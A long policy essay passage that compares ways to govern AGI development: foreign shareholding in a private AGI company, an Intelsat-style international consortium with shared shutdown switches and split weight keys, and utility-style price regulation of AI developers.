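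Owning shares does not secure access to the technology either. Several foreign state funds owned part of Anthropic when the June 2026 order barred foreigners from using its newest models, with no exception for shareholders. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company's prospectus warned of possible similar actions. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes the prospectus's warning that Washington could restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities and that Beijing could retaliate. Under such restrictions, China could own a tenth of an AI company while Chinese firms were barred from using its best products.

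### Officials with shares abroad

The appeal to elites avoids some of these difficulties, because a minister's private holding is too small to interest CFIUS. But it depends on the rival government letting its elites invest, and China restricts them heavily. Chinese citizens may convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency and may not use it to buy foreign securities outside a few approved schemes. In 2022, shortly after Western governments froze the assets of rich Russians, the *Wall Street Journal* reported an internal Communist Party rule that forbids the spouses and children of senior officials from owning property abroad or shares in companies registered overseas.

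The rule suggests that Chinese leaders take Bostrom's idea seriously. They seem to believe that an official with money in America might hesitate in a crisis, and to regard that hesitation as a weakness. A government preparing for conflict will try to remove the financial interests that are supposed to restrain it.

### Fifty dollars of shares and an Israeli election

The best evidence that owning shares can change political views comes from a randomised experiment by Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*. Before Israel's election of March 2015, they randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered either assets that tracked Israeli or Palestinian share prices or vouchers to buy such assets, worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 were the control group. For up to seven weeks, participants in the treatment group could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and they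 lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not connect the questions with the trading. When the researchers asked at the end what might be learned from the trading study, only one person mentioned the election.

In the control group, 24.8% voted for parties of the left, which in Israel mainly means parties that want to restart peace talks, and 35.8% voted for the right. In the treatment group, 30.9% voted for the left and 31.2% for the right. Adjusting for earlier votes, income, religion and other factors hardly changed these differences. If the assets had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the adjusted one about one time in 90 for the left and one time in 15 for the right. The effect on voting intentions was still present a year later.

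The researchers cashed out a third of the treatment group just before the election, and those people's views shifted at least as much as the views of those who still stood to profit from a peaceful outcome, so financial self-interest does not explain the result. Following the market seems to have taught participants to think about what conflict costs the economy. They paid somewhat more attention to economic issues and expected more economic benefit from a peace agreement, and these two changes account for about 30% of their increased support for peace initiatives.

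That is encouraging for wide shareholding, since a $50 stake worked almost as well as a $100 one. It is less encouraging for Bostrom's reasoning, which relies on what shareholders stand to lose. Jha and Shayo found no direct financial effect in their experiment, though they do not rule one out for larger stakes. The shares also did not have to be foreign. Israeli assets changed votes about as much as Palestinian ones, although the comparison is less clear because the Israeli assets also performed better. If domestic shares are enough, a Chinese saver could learn the economic cost of conflict by owning shares listed in Shanghai.

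In the experiment, people with assets were also no more likely than the others to think a peace agreement would improve Israel's security. Among settlers in the West Bank, the estimated effect on votes was zero. Owning shares made peace look more profitable to Israelis but no safer, and the fear of losing an AGI race is largely a fear about safety.

The choice of company also matters. Jha and Shayo mostly used broad indices, banks and telecom firms, whose shares tend to rise when peace looks more likely, and they expected a weaker effect from companies that profit from conflict. AGI Corp might be such a company if an arms race made governments buy more from it.

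All the evidence above concerns voters. For elites, the closest evidence is Jha's earlier research on seventeenth-century England, which linked shareholding to support for parliament's supremacy over the king. Shares changed political loyalties there too, but the country was heading towards civil war.

### Capital ties and the war of 1914

Research on relations between states gives Bostrom some support. Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 and found fewer military disputes between those with open financial markets. *Investing in the Peace* (2001), which Gartzke wrote with Quan Li and Charles Boehmer, offers an explanation. If investors can leave freely, a leader who threatens a neighbour frightens them away and damages his own economy. If he persists anyway, he must be serious, so the neighbour is less likely to mistake his threat for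 a bluff and start a war.

This mechanism differs from Bostrom's because it depends on investors being able to withdraw their money, whereas he wants shareholders with a lasting stake. Gartzke also measured whether governments restrict the movement of capital, which is a poor guide to how much of each other's assets two rivals own. Investment may improve relations, but good relations may also increase investment. China's holdings of US government debt exceeded $1.3 trillion in 2013 and have since fallen by about half, while relations with Washington have worsened.

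The standard counterexample is the First World War. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that the great powers were so closely tied by finance that even the winner of a war would lose by it. Britain was Germany's best customer, London banks financed German trade, and Lloyd's of London insured German ships. On 31 July 1914 Lord Rothschild, head of the Rothschild bank in London, tried to persuade *The Times* to soften its calls for British intervention. The paper's foreign editor, Wickham Steed, saw this as an attempt by German-Jewish finance to bully Britain into neutrality, and *The Times* kept calling for war.

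Rothschild advised restraint, as Bostrom would want an influential investor to do, and his foreign connections became a reason to distrust him. A Chinese official known to own shares in AGI Corp could face similar distrust if he gave the same advice.

Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the outbreak of war in 1914 does not refute the claim that economic ties make war less likely. The crisis began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties, and the closely connected powers had settled several earlier crises peacefully before their alliances drew them into this one. But countries with close economic ties can still end up in a war that starts over something else. For example, the United States and China could each own a large part of AGI Corp and still fight over Taiwan.

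A more recent and stronger example is Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its central bank had about $300 billion of reserves in Western countries and its richest businessmen had houses, yachts and companies there.

### What profit can do for a frightened state

A state that comes second in the race to AGI may lose much more than money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to raise an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Dividends from that project would not compensate a disarmed state, which might also be unable to enforce their payment.

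*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. In the model, developers take more risks the less they value a rival's safe victory compared with their own. A simplified example shows how shares could change this. Suppose a rival state values its own safe victory at 100 and a catastrophe at zero. If it works cautiously, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and if there is no catastrophe, it wins 30% of the time. If it races, those figures are 20% and 50%. Suppose also that half of what it wants from victory is profit, so that owning a fifth of AGI Corp makes an American victory worth 10 points more to it.

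| Rival state | Value of an American victory | Expected value of caution | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly afraid, no shares | 50 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Mildly afraid, a fifth of the shares | 60 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| Very afraid, no shares | 10 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
| Very afraid, a fifth of the shares | 20 | 39.6 | 48.0 |

Holding shares changes the decision of a mildly frightened state, which was already nearly indifferent about racing, but a very frightened state races either way. Bostrom similarly grants that shareholding is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, and claims only that it might reduce the projects' urgency or scale at the margin. Given the evidence, this modest claim is plausible but a stronger one is not.

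He imagines a case in which shares would tip the balance because everyone can see that racing brings an extreme risk of a misaligned superintelligence. But if racing in the example meant a 50% chance of catastrophe, caution would be better, by 27 points to 25, even for a state that owned no shares and placed no value on an American victory. The main reason for caution would be fear of the catastrophe. Shares might still help persuade such a state to give up its own project completely, which is a much larger concession than caution.

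Shares look most useful as a deterrent to sabotage, since an owner who damages a data centre damages its own property. But the loss would be small by military standards. If China owned a fifth of a company worth $1 trillion, an attack that destroyed a tenth of the company's value would cost China $20 billion, less than a tenth of its official annual defence budget. Shares that are easy to sell are also a weak deterrent because China could sell some of them before an attack, although a sale that large might at least warn the Americans.

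Bostrom suggests that states could add arms-control agreements or non-aggression pacts if rivals need more reassurance. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors check what AGI Corp was building for the Pentagon would address the military fear directly, whether or not China owned shares.

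## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AGI

An arms-control treaty would leave AGI Corp's owners in place. Governments that wanted more than inspections could own the developer together, as they once owned Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend as a model. Intelsat's largest member was Comsat, a private American company that resembles Bostrom's AGI Corp more closely than Intelsat does.

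### Comsat, a private company with a public task

In the summer of 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators it wanted to build an international satellite system. Its satellites would move across the sky, so every country that used them would need an expensive ground station. Most calls ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries. President Kennedy wanted to reach those countries with an American system, and after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961 he wanted a space contest he could win. His officials disagreed about who should own the system. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected legislation to take longer, while the State Department wanted public ownership for diplomatic reasons and the Justice Department feared a monopoly.

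As a compromise, the U.S. Congress authorised a for-profit company that would not be a government agency in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. The president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent, telephone and telegraph carriers that owned shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The Act reserved half of the shares for the carriers and limited every other shareholder to 10%. Foreigners could own at most a fifth of the other half, or about a tenth of the company. Bostrom would let a single country own twice that share of AGI Corp.

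Comsat also faced much stricter regulation than an ordinary company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controlled its prices, approved the technical design of its satellites, and had to authorise every loan and, after the first issue, every new issue of shares. Comsat had to tell the State Department about its foreign negotiations. The attorney general could ask a court to stop it from acting against the purposes of the Act, which included service to less developed countries.

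Congress also reserved the right to change or repeal the Act at any time, whereas Bostrom wants governments to promise investors that they will leave the company alone. Investors still wanted more shares than Comsat had to sell when it offered $200 million worth in June 1964, about $2 billion in today's money.

The carriers' half of the shares created a conflict of interest. AT&T, ITT and Western Union were among the owners, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. Carriers were Comsat's main customers, and some of them owned undersea cables that competed with its satellites. In 1966, after the Pentagon tried to lease 30 circuits directly from Comsat, the FCC ruled that Comsat should normally sell to the carriers, who could resell to the customer. A carrier's shares in Comsat might earn less than its cables did, so the Comsat directors it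 voted for had a reason to keep satellite service from becoming too cheap. The Act dealt with this only partly, by forbidding any carrier to vote for more than three directors. AT&T sold its shares in 1973.

Amazon and Alphabet have a similar mix of interests in Anthropic. They own shares in it, sell it computing power and develop competing models, but their shares carry no voting rights.

### Votes by telephone traffic

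The US government had promised an international system before it had much idea how one would work. It kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poor countries to demand one vote each. Western European governments bargained as a bloc, and the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Fifteen countries signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, two years after the Act, although only 11 of the signatures were legally effective, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

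Each member had a quota that determined both its share of the investment and its votes. The quotas followed estimates of international telephone traffic, which also included calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. This increased the American figure. Comsat, which signed for the United States, started with 61%. The Europeans together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%.

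Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but this is probably an error. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. A 60.1% share would then have fallen to 49.9%, below the American minimum of 50.5% that Forethought itself reports. A 61% share would have fallen to 50.6%, just above that minimum.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia could not supply that alone, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them if the other three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

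Comsat also managed the satellites for all the members, supervised by a committee on which it cast most of the votes. At the same time, it owed its shareholders a profit and took foreign-policy advice from the State Department. The allies tolerated this arrangement because the agreement promised them a renegotiation, and they expected to have better technology by then.

Talks on a permanent treaty began in February 1969, and the treaty took effect four years later. The treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), capped every member at 40% of the votes on the board of governors and spread any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. A member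 with 40% could therefore no longer block a decision without three other governors. Comsat also had to give up managing the system by 1979.

The treaty added two larger assemblies, one for governments and one for the telecommunications bodies that represented them. The treaty gives each body in the second assembly one vote, rather than weighting votes by use as Forethought describes.

### How much a 4% member paid and received

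A companion Operating Agreement contained the financial rules. The Republic of Cyprus reprinted the agreement's English text in a law called *περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών διά Δορυφόρων* (1998). Every year, Intelsat set each member's investment share equal to that member's share of total satellite use, with a minimum of 0.05%.

The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) use the example of a member whose old quota was 3% but who accounted for 4% of use. If Intelsat's property were worth $300 million, the member would have to buy another 1% for $3 million, and the money would go to members whose shares had fallen. If Intelsat then needed $100 million for new satellites, the member would contribute $4 million. If all of the member's use were for international calls, it would also have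 4% of the votes on the board.

Suppose the members were the only users and paid $130 million in charges over a year. The member would pay 4% of this, or $5.2 million. Intelsat would spend $50 million on running costs, return $50 million of capital to the members, and pay them $30 million as compensation for the use of their money, at a rate close to world interest rates plus an allowance for risk. The member would receive $2 million of the returned capital and $1.2 million of the compensation.

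The member's net cost was $2 million, exactly 4% of the running costs. Everything it received came from the charges it had paid. Members whose use matched their investment could not profit from one another, so Intelsat worked more like a cooperative than an ordinary company.

AGI Corp and most proposed AGI consortia differ greatly from this. Their owners would earn profits from outside customers, and a shareholder with 4% would be entitled to 4% of the profit even if it never used the product. Governments sharing an AGI developer would therefore have far more to fight over than Intelsat's members, whose profits largely cancelled out.

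### Success, then competition

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and covered all the inhabited continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It used satellites that stay above the same point on the equator, which suited countries that could not afford elaborate ground stations. Many developing countries joined, and every user paid the same rate for the same service. For more than ten years, Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* already claimed that it had shown how many states could develop an advanced technology together, efficiently and quickly.

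Intelsat did not become the single worldwide system its founders wanted. The Soviet Union proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and signed the agreement creating it with its allies in 1971. Intersputnik gave each member one vote, while Intelsat's voting rule gave little power to a country that made few international calls. Intersputnik remained tiny, and Intelsat's own members did much more to weaken its monopoly.

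At first the United States could enforce that monopoly because nobody else in the West could launch a communications satellite. A 1965 presidential directive barred American rockets from launching satellites outside Intelsat. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, but only after its owners agreed not to use it commercially. The restriction strengthened Europe's case for building its own rocket, and Europe launched the first Ariane in 1979 and a regional satellite in 1983. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

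The United States now has similar control over advanced AI chips, and MacAskill would use such power to enforce his project's monopoly. Judging by Symphonie, this can work for a decade, but it gives even allies a reason to build substitutes. A decade would be enough if AGI arrived within a few years, but not if the project had to restrain everyone else for longer.

By the 1990s rich countries had other suppliers, and the end of the Cold War had weakened Washington's political reasons for supporting Intelsat. The Senate Commerce Committee (1999) cited extraordinary technological and market changes in recommending a bill to privatise Intelsat, and the organisation's members privatised it in 2001. Private-equity firms later bought the company and left it with heavy debts. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, owing about $15 billion. Creditors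 took over the company, and the satellite operator SES bought it in 2025 for $3.1 billion. Bostrom mentions Intelsat's years on the stock exchange when he argues that private money can replace state funding, but they are a discouraging example.

After the sale of Intelsat, a small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to protect service to poor and remote countries. It also looks after the orbital positions and radio frequencies that its member states regard as their common heritage, but it has struggled to protect them. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) says that several positions have disappeared in recent years. The government responsible for registering one of them asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment would have strengthened its protection. If states sold an AGI consortium to investors, they would likewise struggle to enforce public rights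 against the new owners.

### How far the precedent carries over

MacAskill and Hadshar find Intelsat's early years encouraging. The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone, but shared it because it wanted prestige, foreign ground stations and access to radio frequencies. Its allies got technical information and some influence. An interim agreement among a few countries was quick to negotiate, and weighted votes let the United States lead while still giving the other members a say. They think the same approach could persuade the United States to share an AGI project, though they take no position in their 2025 report on whether such a project is a good idea.

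Supporters of copying Intelsat for AGI acknowledge important differences between the two cases. AGI could be far more useful to armed forces than communications satellites, which would make governments less willing to share it. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from American military programmes. The United States also needs its allies more now, because it depends on Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. This gives the allies more reason to expect good terms, but it could also slow negotiations, since Europe's weakness in 1964 was one reason the Intelsat talks ended so quickly.

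The AI companies' position seems a more serious obstacle. In 1962 the US government controlled every American rocket capable of reaching orbit and had paid for much of the research. AT&T had an experimental satellite but no satellite business to lose. Today's AI companies own the models, employ the researchers and earn tens of billions of dollars a year from customers. To put them under a consortium, a government would have to get their cooperation by some means, such as payment or threats.

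### A treaty with nine founders

In January 2026 MacAskill published a detailed design with Forethought, including a draft treaty in plain English. He was sure that many details were wrong, but wanted to give people something concrete to criticise. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder because including it might make China less willing to join. Taiwan and China could both invest later as ordinary members.

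| Owners | Equity | Do they pay for it? | Do they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Countries that comply with the limits on training | 10% | No | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Yes | Only the countries |

Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a developer in a member country would need the project's approval for any training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The developer would also have to let the project check that the new model could not automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

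Countries outside the project that also complied would be "in good standing". They would receive part of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use the technology to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI products and the chips they depend on.

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. MacAskill does not specify how many leaders would have to agree. If one were enough, any of nine governments could stop the project, for example to extract concessions. Bostrom's scheme of shared keys avoids this by setting a threshold. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the design with its footnotes, MacAskill admits that the United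 States might not accept the switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

The founders would also divide among themselves the key to the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each participant knows one other point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one participant learns nothing about the secret, but two can combine their points to draw the line and find it. With a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, but five would learn nothing about the key.

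This protects stored weights much better than weights in use. Ordinary computers have to decrypt a model before they can run it, so a government that had seized the building might then copy the weights unless special hardware prevented it.

### Private shareholders and AI companies in the consortium

Even the original Intelsat had private investors, so Bostrom's description of private investment as a key difference between his model and an Intelsat for AGI is too simple. Intelsat's treaty let each government appoint a public or private body to invest and vote, and Comsat's shareholders were private. The Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964) shows that the Philippines also took part through a company, the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation.

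MacAskill's design, published six months after Bostrom's paper, allows private investors. Companies and individuals could compete with governments for the 23% on sale and would receive profits in proportion to their investment, but they would have no votes. The important difference from the OGI model is therefore that private shareholders can elect the directors in the OGI model, while only governments would control the project in MacAskill's design.

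The project would pay one or more existing AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI as contractors, and it would own the resulting models and inventions. Its members could later vote to transfer the commercial rights to a company. MacAskill hopes the companies would find the work attractive because the project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise expect.

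Bostrom doubts this. An AI company that now chooses its own products and keeps its own profits may not want to build what a group of governments orders. Congress offered AT&T and the other carriers half of Comsat's voting shares and six seats on the board. MacAskill offers AI companies less, though they have much more to lose. Anthropic's listing has made the problem harder, because a ban on independent frontier training would now hurt public shareholders as well as the company's founders and early backers.

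### The company and the consortium compared

The OGI model has a clear advantage in speed because its companies already exist. Bostrom notes that a treaty could strengthen their position later. Intelsat's founders needed two years to negotiate even an interim agreement and another five to reach worldwide coverage. However, the full OGI model includes new laws, stronger boards and international promises, which could also take years. The companies can start before these are in place, but for now that means operating without most of the model's protections.

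The difference in funding is greater still. MacAskill thinks the largest training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since 10% of the equity is free, owners of the other 90% would have to cover the entire cost of such a run. The United States would pay about $578 billion, more than five times what Anthropic raised in its listing and the accompanying private placement. The other eight founders would together pay $167 billion. Congress would have to approve the US share, whereas a company can raise money from anyone who expects a good return.

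Foreign governments would have a financial reason to prefer the consortium once it became profitable. A US-based AGI Corp that earned $1 trillion would owe about $210 billion in federal corporate tax, and a country with 2% of the shares would be entitled to $15.8 billion of the remainder. If the consortium earned the same amount and were exempt from such taxes, as Intelsat was, a 2% share would bring in $20 billion. Bostrom thinks the tax revenue could make his model especially attractive to Washington. But the US government would receive $520 billion from its 52% of the consortium, so it would have to decide whether the extra income justified an enormous investment that the tax revenue would not require.

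The free equity would also help countries that could not afford many shares. If 184 countries with a combined 7.5 billion people qualified, the part that MacAskill divides equally between countries would give each about $272 million a year. The part he divides by population would add $6.67 per person. Malawi, with about 22 million people, would receive roughly $420 million a year, or $19 per person.

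Bostrom concedes that people may find a joint project between governments a more fitting way to introduce AGI than a foreign corporation. MacAskill calls his small group of founding countries unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give other countries any real influence. Countries outside the group might well prefer its profits to those of an American company but consider neither legitimate.

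Neither arrangement is obviously better at keeping secrets. MacAskill expects governments to protect an AGI project better than private companies would, but he accepts that adding more countries creates more opportunities for theft. Five of the founding countries he proposes have long experience of sharing intelligence, which partly answers Bostrom's worry about international staff. The original Intelsat is a poor model for secrecy because it gave members free access to its inventions and technical data, which was one of Europe's main reasons for joining. An AGI consortium would have to keep its most valuable technology secret, so it would need to offer its members something else.

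Neither arrangement creates a monopoly just by existing. Under OGI-1, foreign competitors would remain. MacAskill's ban would cover all member countries, and his penalties would put pressure on other countries. China might yield more readily to an intergovernmental body than to an American company, but MacAskill's version would not give China founder's rights. Even if China bought the entire 23%, the United States and the other founders would still have 67% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority without China.

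Bostrom prefers private shareholders largely because powerful investors could defend the project against its host government. MacAskill's revised design would offer some of this protection, since its non-voting investors would have the same financial reason to object to a seizure. It does little to address Bostrom's other objections, namely the cost to governments, the companies' resistance and the need for a new legal structure.

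MacAskill gives more weight to two dangers that private shareholding does not remove: a race between developers and a slide into dictatorship in the leading country. He expects a coalition of democracies to demand checks on each member's power, because each will fear domination by the others. He also thinks it unlikely that most democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so a would-be dictator in one country would probably face opposition from the rest.

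He is less confident in the proposal than when he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the alignment problem. Both would reduce the need for a monopoly that can pause development. He also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet than to expect an explosive takeoff, which would make an international project less likely. He describes the note as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research.

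### What a 52% vote leaves the other members

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. For major decisions, MacAskill requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include setting the AI's fundamental goals, releasing its weights and deploying a model. Under the draft treaty, choosing the contractor and enforcing the rules are also major decisions.

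At least six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision. The United States can block any such decision because the other members cannot reach two-thirds of the votes without it. To pass one, it needs five other founders and, if all the equity votes, nearly 15% of the votes beyond its own 52%. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, any five of them supply only about 9%, and the rest must come from the other three founders or from countries outside the founding group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany must all vote together to block a major decision without other members' help, but by doing so they can stop the United States from deploying a model. Under the OGI model, allied governments would have this power only if the host government granted it.

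The draft treaty weakens this protection considerably, perhaps by mistake. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the separate requirement that the founders agree. It also ties votes to equity while denying votes to private investors. MacAskill does not explain what happens to the votes their shares would have carried. If those votes disappear, the American share of the vote rises above 52%.

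| Who buys the 23% on sale | Do countries with free equity vote? | American part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Only countries | Yes | 52% |
| Only countries | No | 58% |
| Only private investors | Yes | 68% |
| Only private investors | No | 78% |

In the last two cases the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes and could make every major decision alone. If the free equity carries no votes, the United States would reach that point as soon as private investors owned 12% of the project. If the missing votes still count towards the total, a small founder could instead block a major decision by refusing its consent. With private investors holding the 23% and no votes for the free equity, the United States and the other founders would have 67% between them, and each of the eight smaller founders would have nearly 2% if their shares were equal. A finished treaty would have to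 settle this, most simply by restoring the founders' separate vote.

Which decisions count as major matters as much as the percentage of votes they require. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, the United States needed allied votes for budgets and launches. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes neither the budget nor the start of a training run, although members would have to agree on a general safety policy by a two-thirds majority. If that policy did not cover a particular run, the United States could order it even if all eight allies objected. The allies would have a say in whether to deploy the new model, but a misaligned system might cause a catastrophe before anyone proposed deploying it. Adding large training runs to the list would give the allies a say before those runs began.

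The allies' bargaining power would also weaken over time. Before AGI exists, the Netherlands can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and Japan can threaten to withhold materials. These threats would lose much of their force once the project had enough chips, and half of its computers would be on American territory. The shutdown switches and the divided key would then be the allies' main defence if the American government decided to ignore the treaty.

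Intelsat's European members could accept a weak position in 1964 because they expected to be stronger when the permanent negotiations began less than five years later. MacAskill's draft promises permanent arrangements by 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever is earlier. If the project succeeds, the United States, with most of the votes and half the computers, could become much stronger during those five years. The allies would do better to negotiate the permanent terms before AGI, while the United States still needs their computers.

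## AI developers as regulated utilities

A government can have firm control over AGI Corp without owning it, either alone or with other countries. American states have controlled the prices and building plans of private electricity companies for more than a century, and the federal government regulated Comsat in much the same way. Private utilities, known as investor-owned utilities, supply about 70% of the electricity and 95% of the natural gas in the United States, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026).

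The legal idea behind utility regulation predates electric power. American law once applied similar rules to wharves, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses, as the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman recounts in *AI as a Public Utility* (2026). Officials never had an exact test for which businesses to include, but most of the businesses they chose sold a service that other businesses needed, in a market where customers had little choice of supplier.

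### The bargain between company and state

The state gives a utility the exclusive right to serve a territory. In return, the company must serve everyone there who pays, at prices set by a public commission. It also needs the commission's approval for major investments. Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* describes trial-like hearings in which opponents can demand documents and testify, and whose results courts can review.

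To set prices, the commission works out how much the company may collect from all its customers in a year:

Revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × invested capital)

Depreciation gradually repays investors for equipment as it wears out. Invested capital is the money they have put in and not yet got back.

Suppose an AI developer called Lantern has $100 billion of invested capital, on which the commission allows a 9% return. Each year it spends $30 billion on staff, electricity and other operating costs, and its equipment depreciates by $20 billion. Lantern may collect $30 billion + $20 billion + $9 billion, or $59 billion, before any allowance for income tax. If the whole $9 billion belonged to shareholders and Lantern paid the 21% federal tax on profits, the total would rise to about $61.4 billion.

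This arrangement gives investors some of the protection Bostrom wants, and courts enforce it. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a utility's return should match what investors could earn from businesses of similar risk and be high enough to attract new capital. But a utility cannot count on recovering the cost of every project. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Court let Pennsylvania stop a company from charging customers for about $35 million it had spent on nuclear plants it later cancelled. If a regulator halted Lantern's next model before release, investors might likewise have to absorb the cost of training it.

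A capped return also makes little sense for a company that may fail. If there is a 50% chance that Lantern will be worthless in a year, someone who invests $100 for a 9% return would end up with $54.50 on average. Price regulation therefore suits a developer with secure customers much better than one that is still trying to build AGI. If a developer had already succeeded, the cap would keep early shareholders from collecting enormous profits and pass the savings to customers.

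The formula has an important advantage for safety. If Lantern spends another $3 billion a year on testing and the commission approves, its permitted revenue rises to $62 billion and its shareholders lose nothing. A developer with unregulated competitors making the same investment would have to accept lower profits or risk losing customers to a less careful company. The commission could also let Lantern keep earning its return during a safety halt, which would give shareholders less reason to oppose it.

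### A reward for buying computers

Lantern profits only from the return on its invested capital, because customers repay its operating costs and depreciation without a markup. It can therefore earn more by investing more. If Lantern can raise money at 7% and the commission allows a 9% return, another $10 billion of computing equipment brings in $900 million a year and costs $700 million a year to finance, leaving shareholders $200 million.

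This is the Averch-Johnson effect, after the economists who described it in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962). An unregulated company that wants to keep its costs down invests in machines until an extra dollar spent on them adds as much output as an extra dollar spent on workers. In the Averch-Johnson model, a regulated company continues past that point, because it behaves as if capital cost only

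r − [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (s − r)

where r is the true cost of capital, s is the allowed return, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the limit on profit binds more tightly. If λ is 0.5, Lantern treats capital that costs 7% as though it cost 5%.

Suppose Lantern can meet next year's demand either by paying engineers $1 billion a year to make its models run more efficiently or by buying $10 billion of computers that last five years. The table gives the figures for the first year.

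| | Hire engineers | Buy computers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Lantern, including financing | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Charge to customers | $1.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Gain to shareholders | None | $0.2 billion |

An unregulated company would hire the engineers, but Lantern's shareholders do better if it buys the computers, even though customers then pay almost three times as much. Buying the computers could also make AI more dangerous, because computers bought to serve customers can train a more advanced model at night. A price regulator could therefore reward the build-up of computing power that a safety regulator is trying to slow.

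Averch and Johnson applied their model to American telephone and telegraph companies. They warned that such a company may enter other regulated markets even at a loss, and drive out competitors, because the additional capital raises the total profit regulators allow it to earn. Lantern might buy power stations for the same reason.

The effect disappears if the commission sets the return at exactly 7%, but nobody can observe a company's cost of capital precisely. Economists who looked for the effect in American power companies in the 1970s disagreed about whether it existed. Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, still argues that the present system encourages electricity companies to build inefficiently and raise prices. Flood (2026) reports in *Governing the Grid* that utilities requested a record $31 billion in price increases in 2025. That figure alone does not prove overbuilding,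 since data centres are adding much real demand.

Utility regulation would financially reward Lantern for adding computing power, but a commission can counter this effect by refusing to approve an investment. Electricity commissions ask whether customers need a new power station. A commission for AI could also ask whether Lantern could control the models it would be able to train with a new data centre.

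Another solution is to cap prices instead of profits, as Britain did when it privatised British Telecom in 1984. The company keeps whatever it saves, so it has no reason to buy unnecessary equipment. But it also gains by cutting its safety budget, which makes a price cap a poor choice for an AI developer unless somebody else enforces the safety rules.

### Who wants AI regulated as a utility

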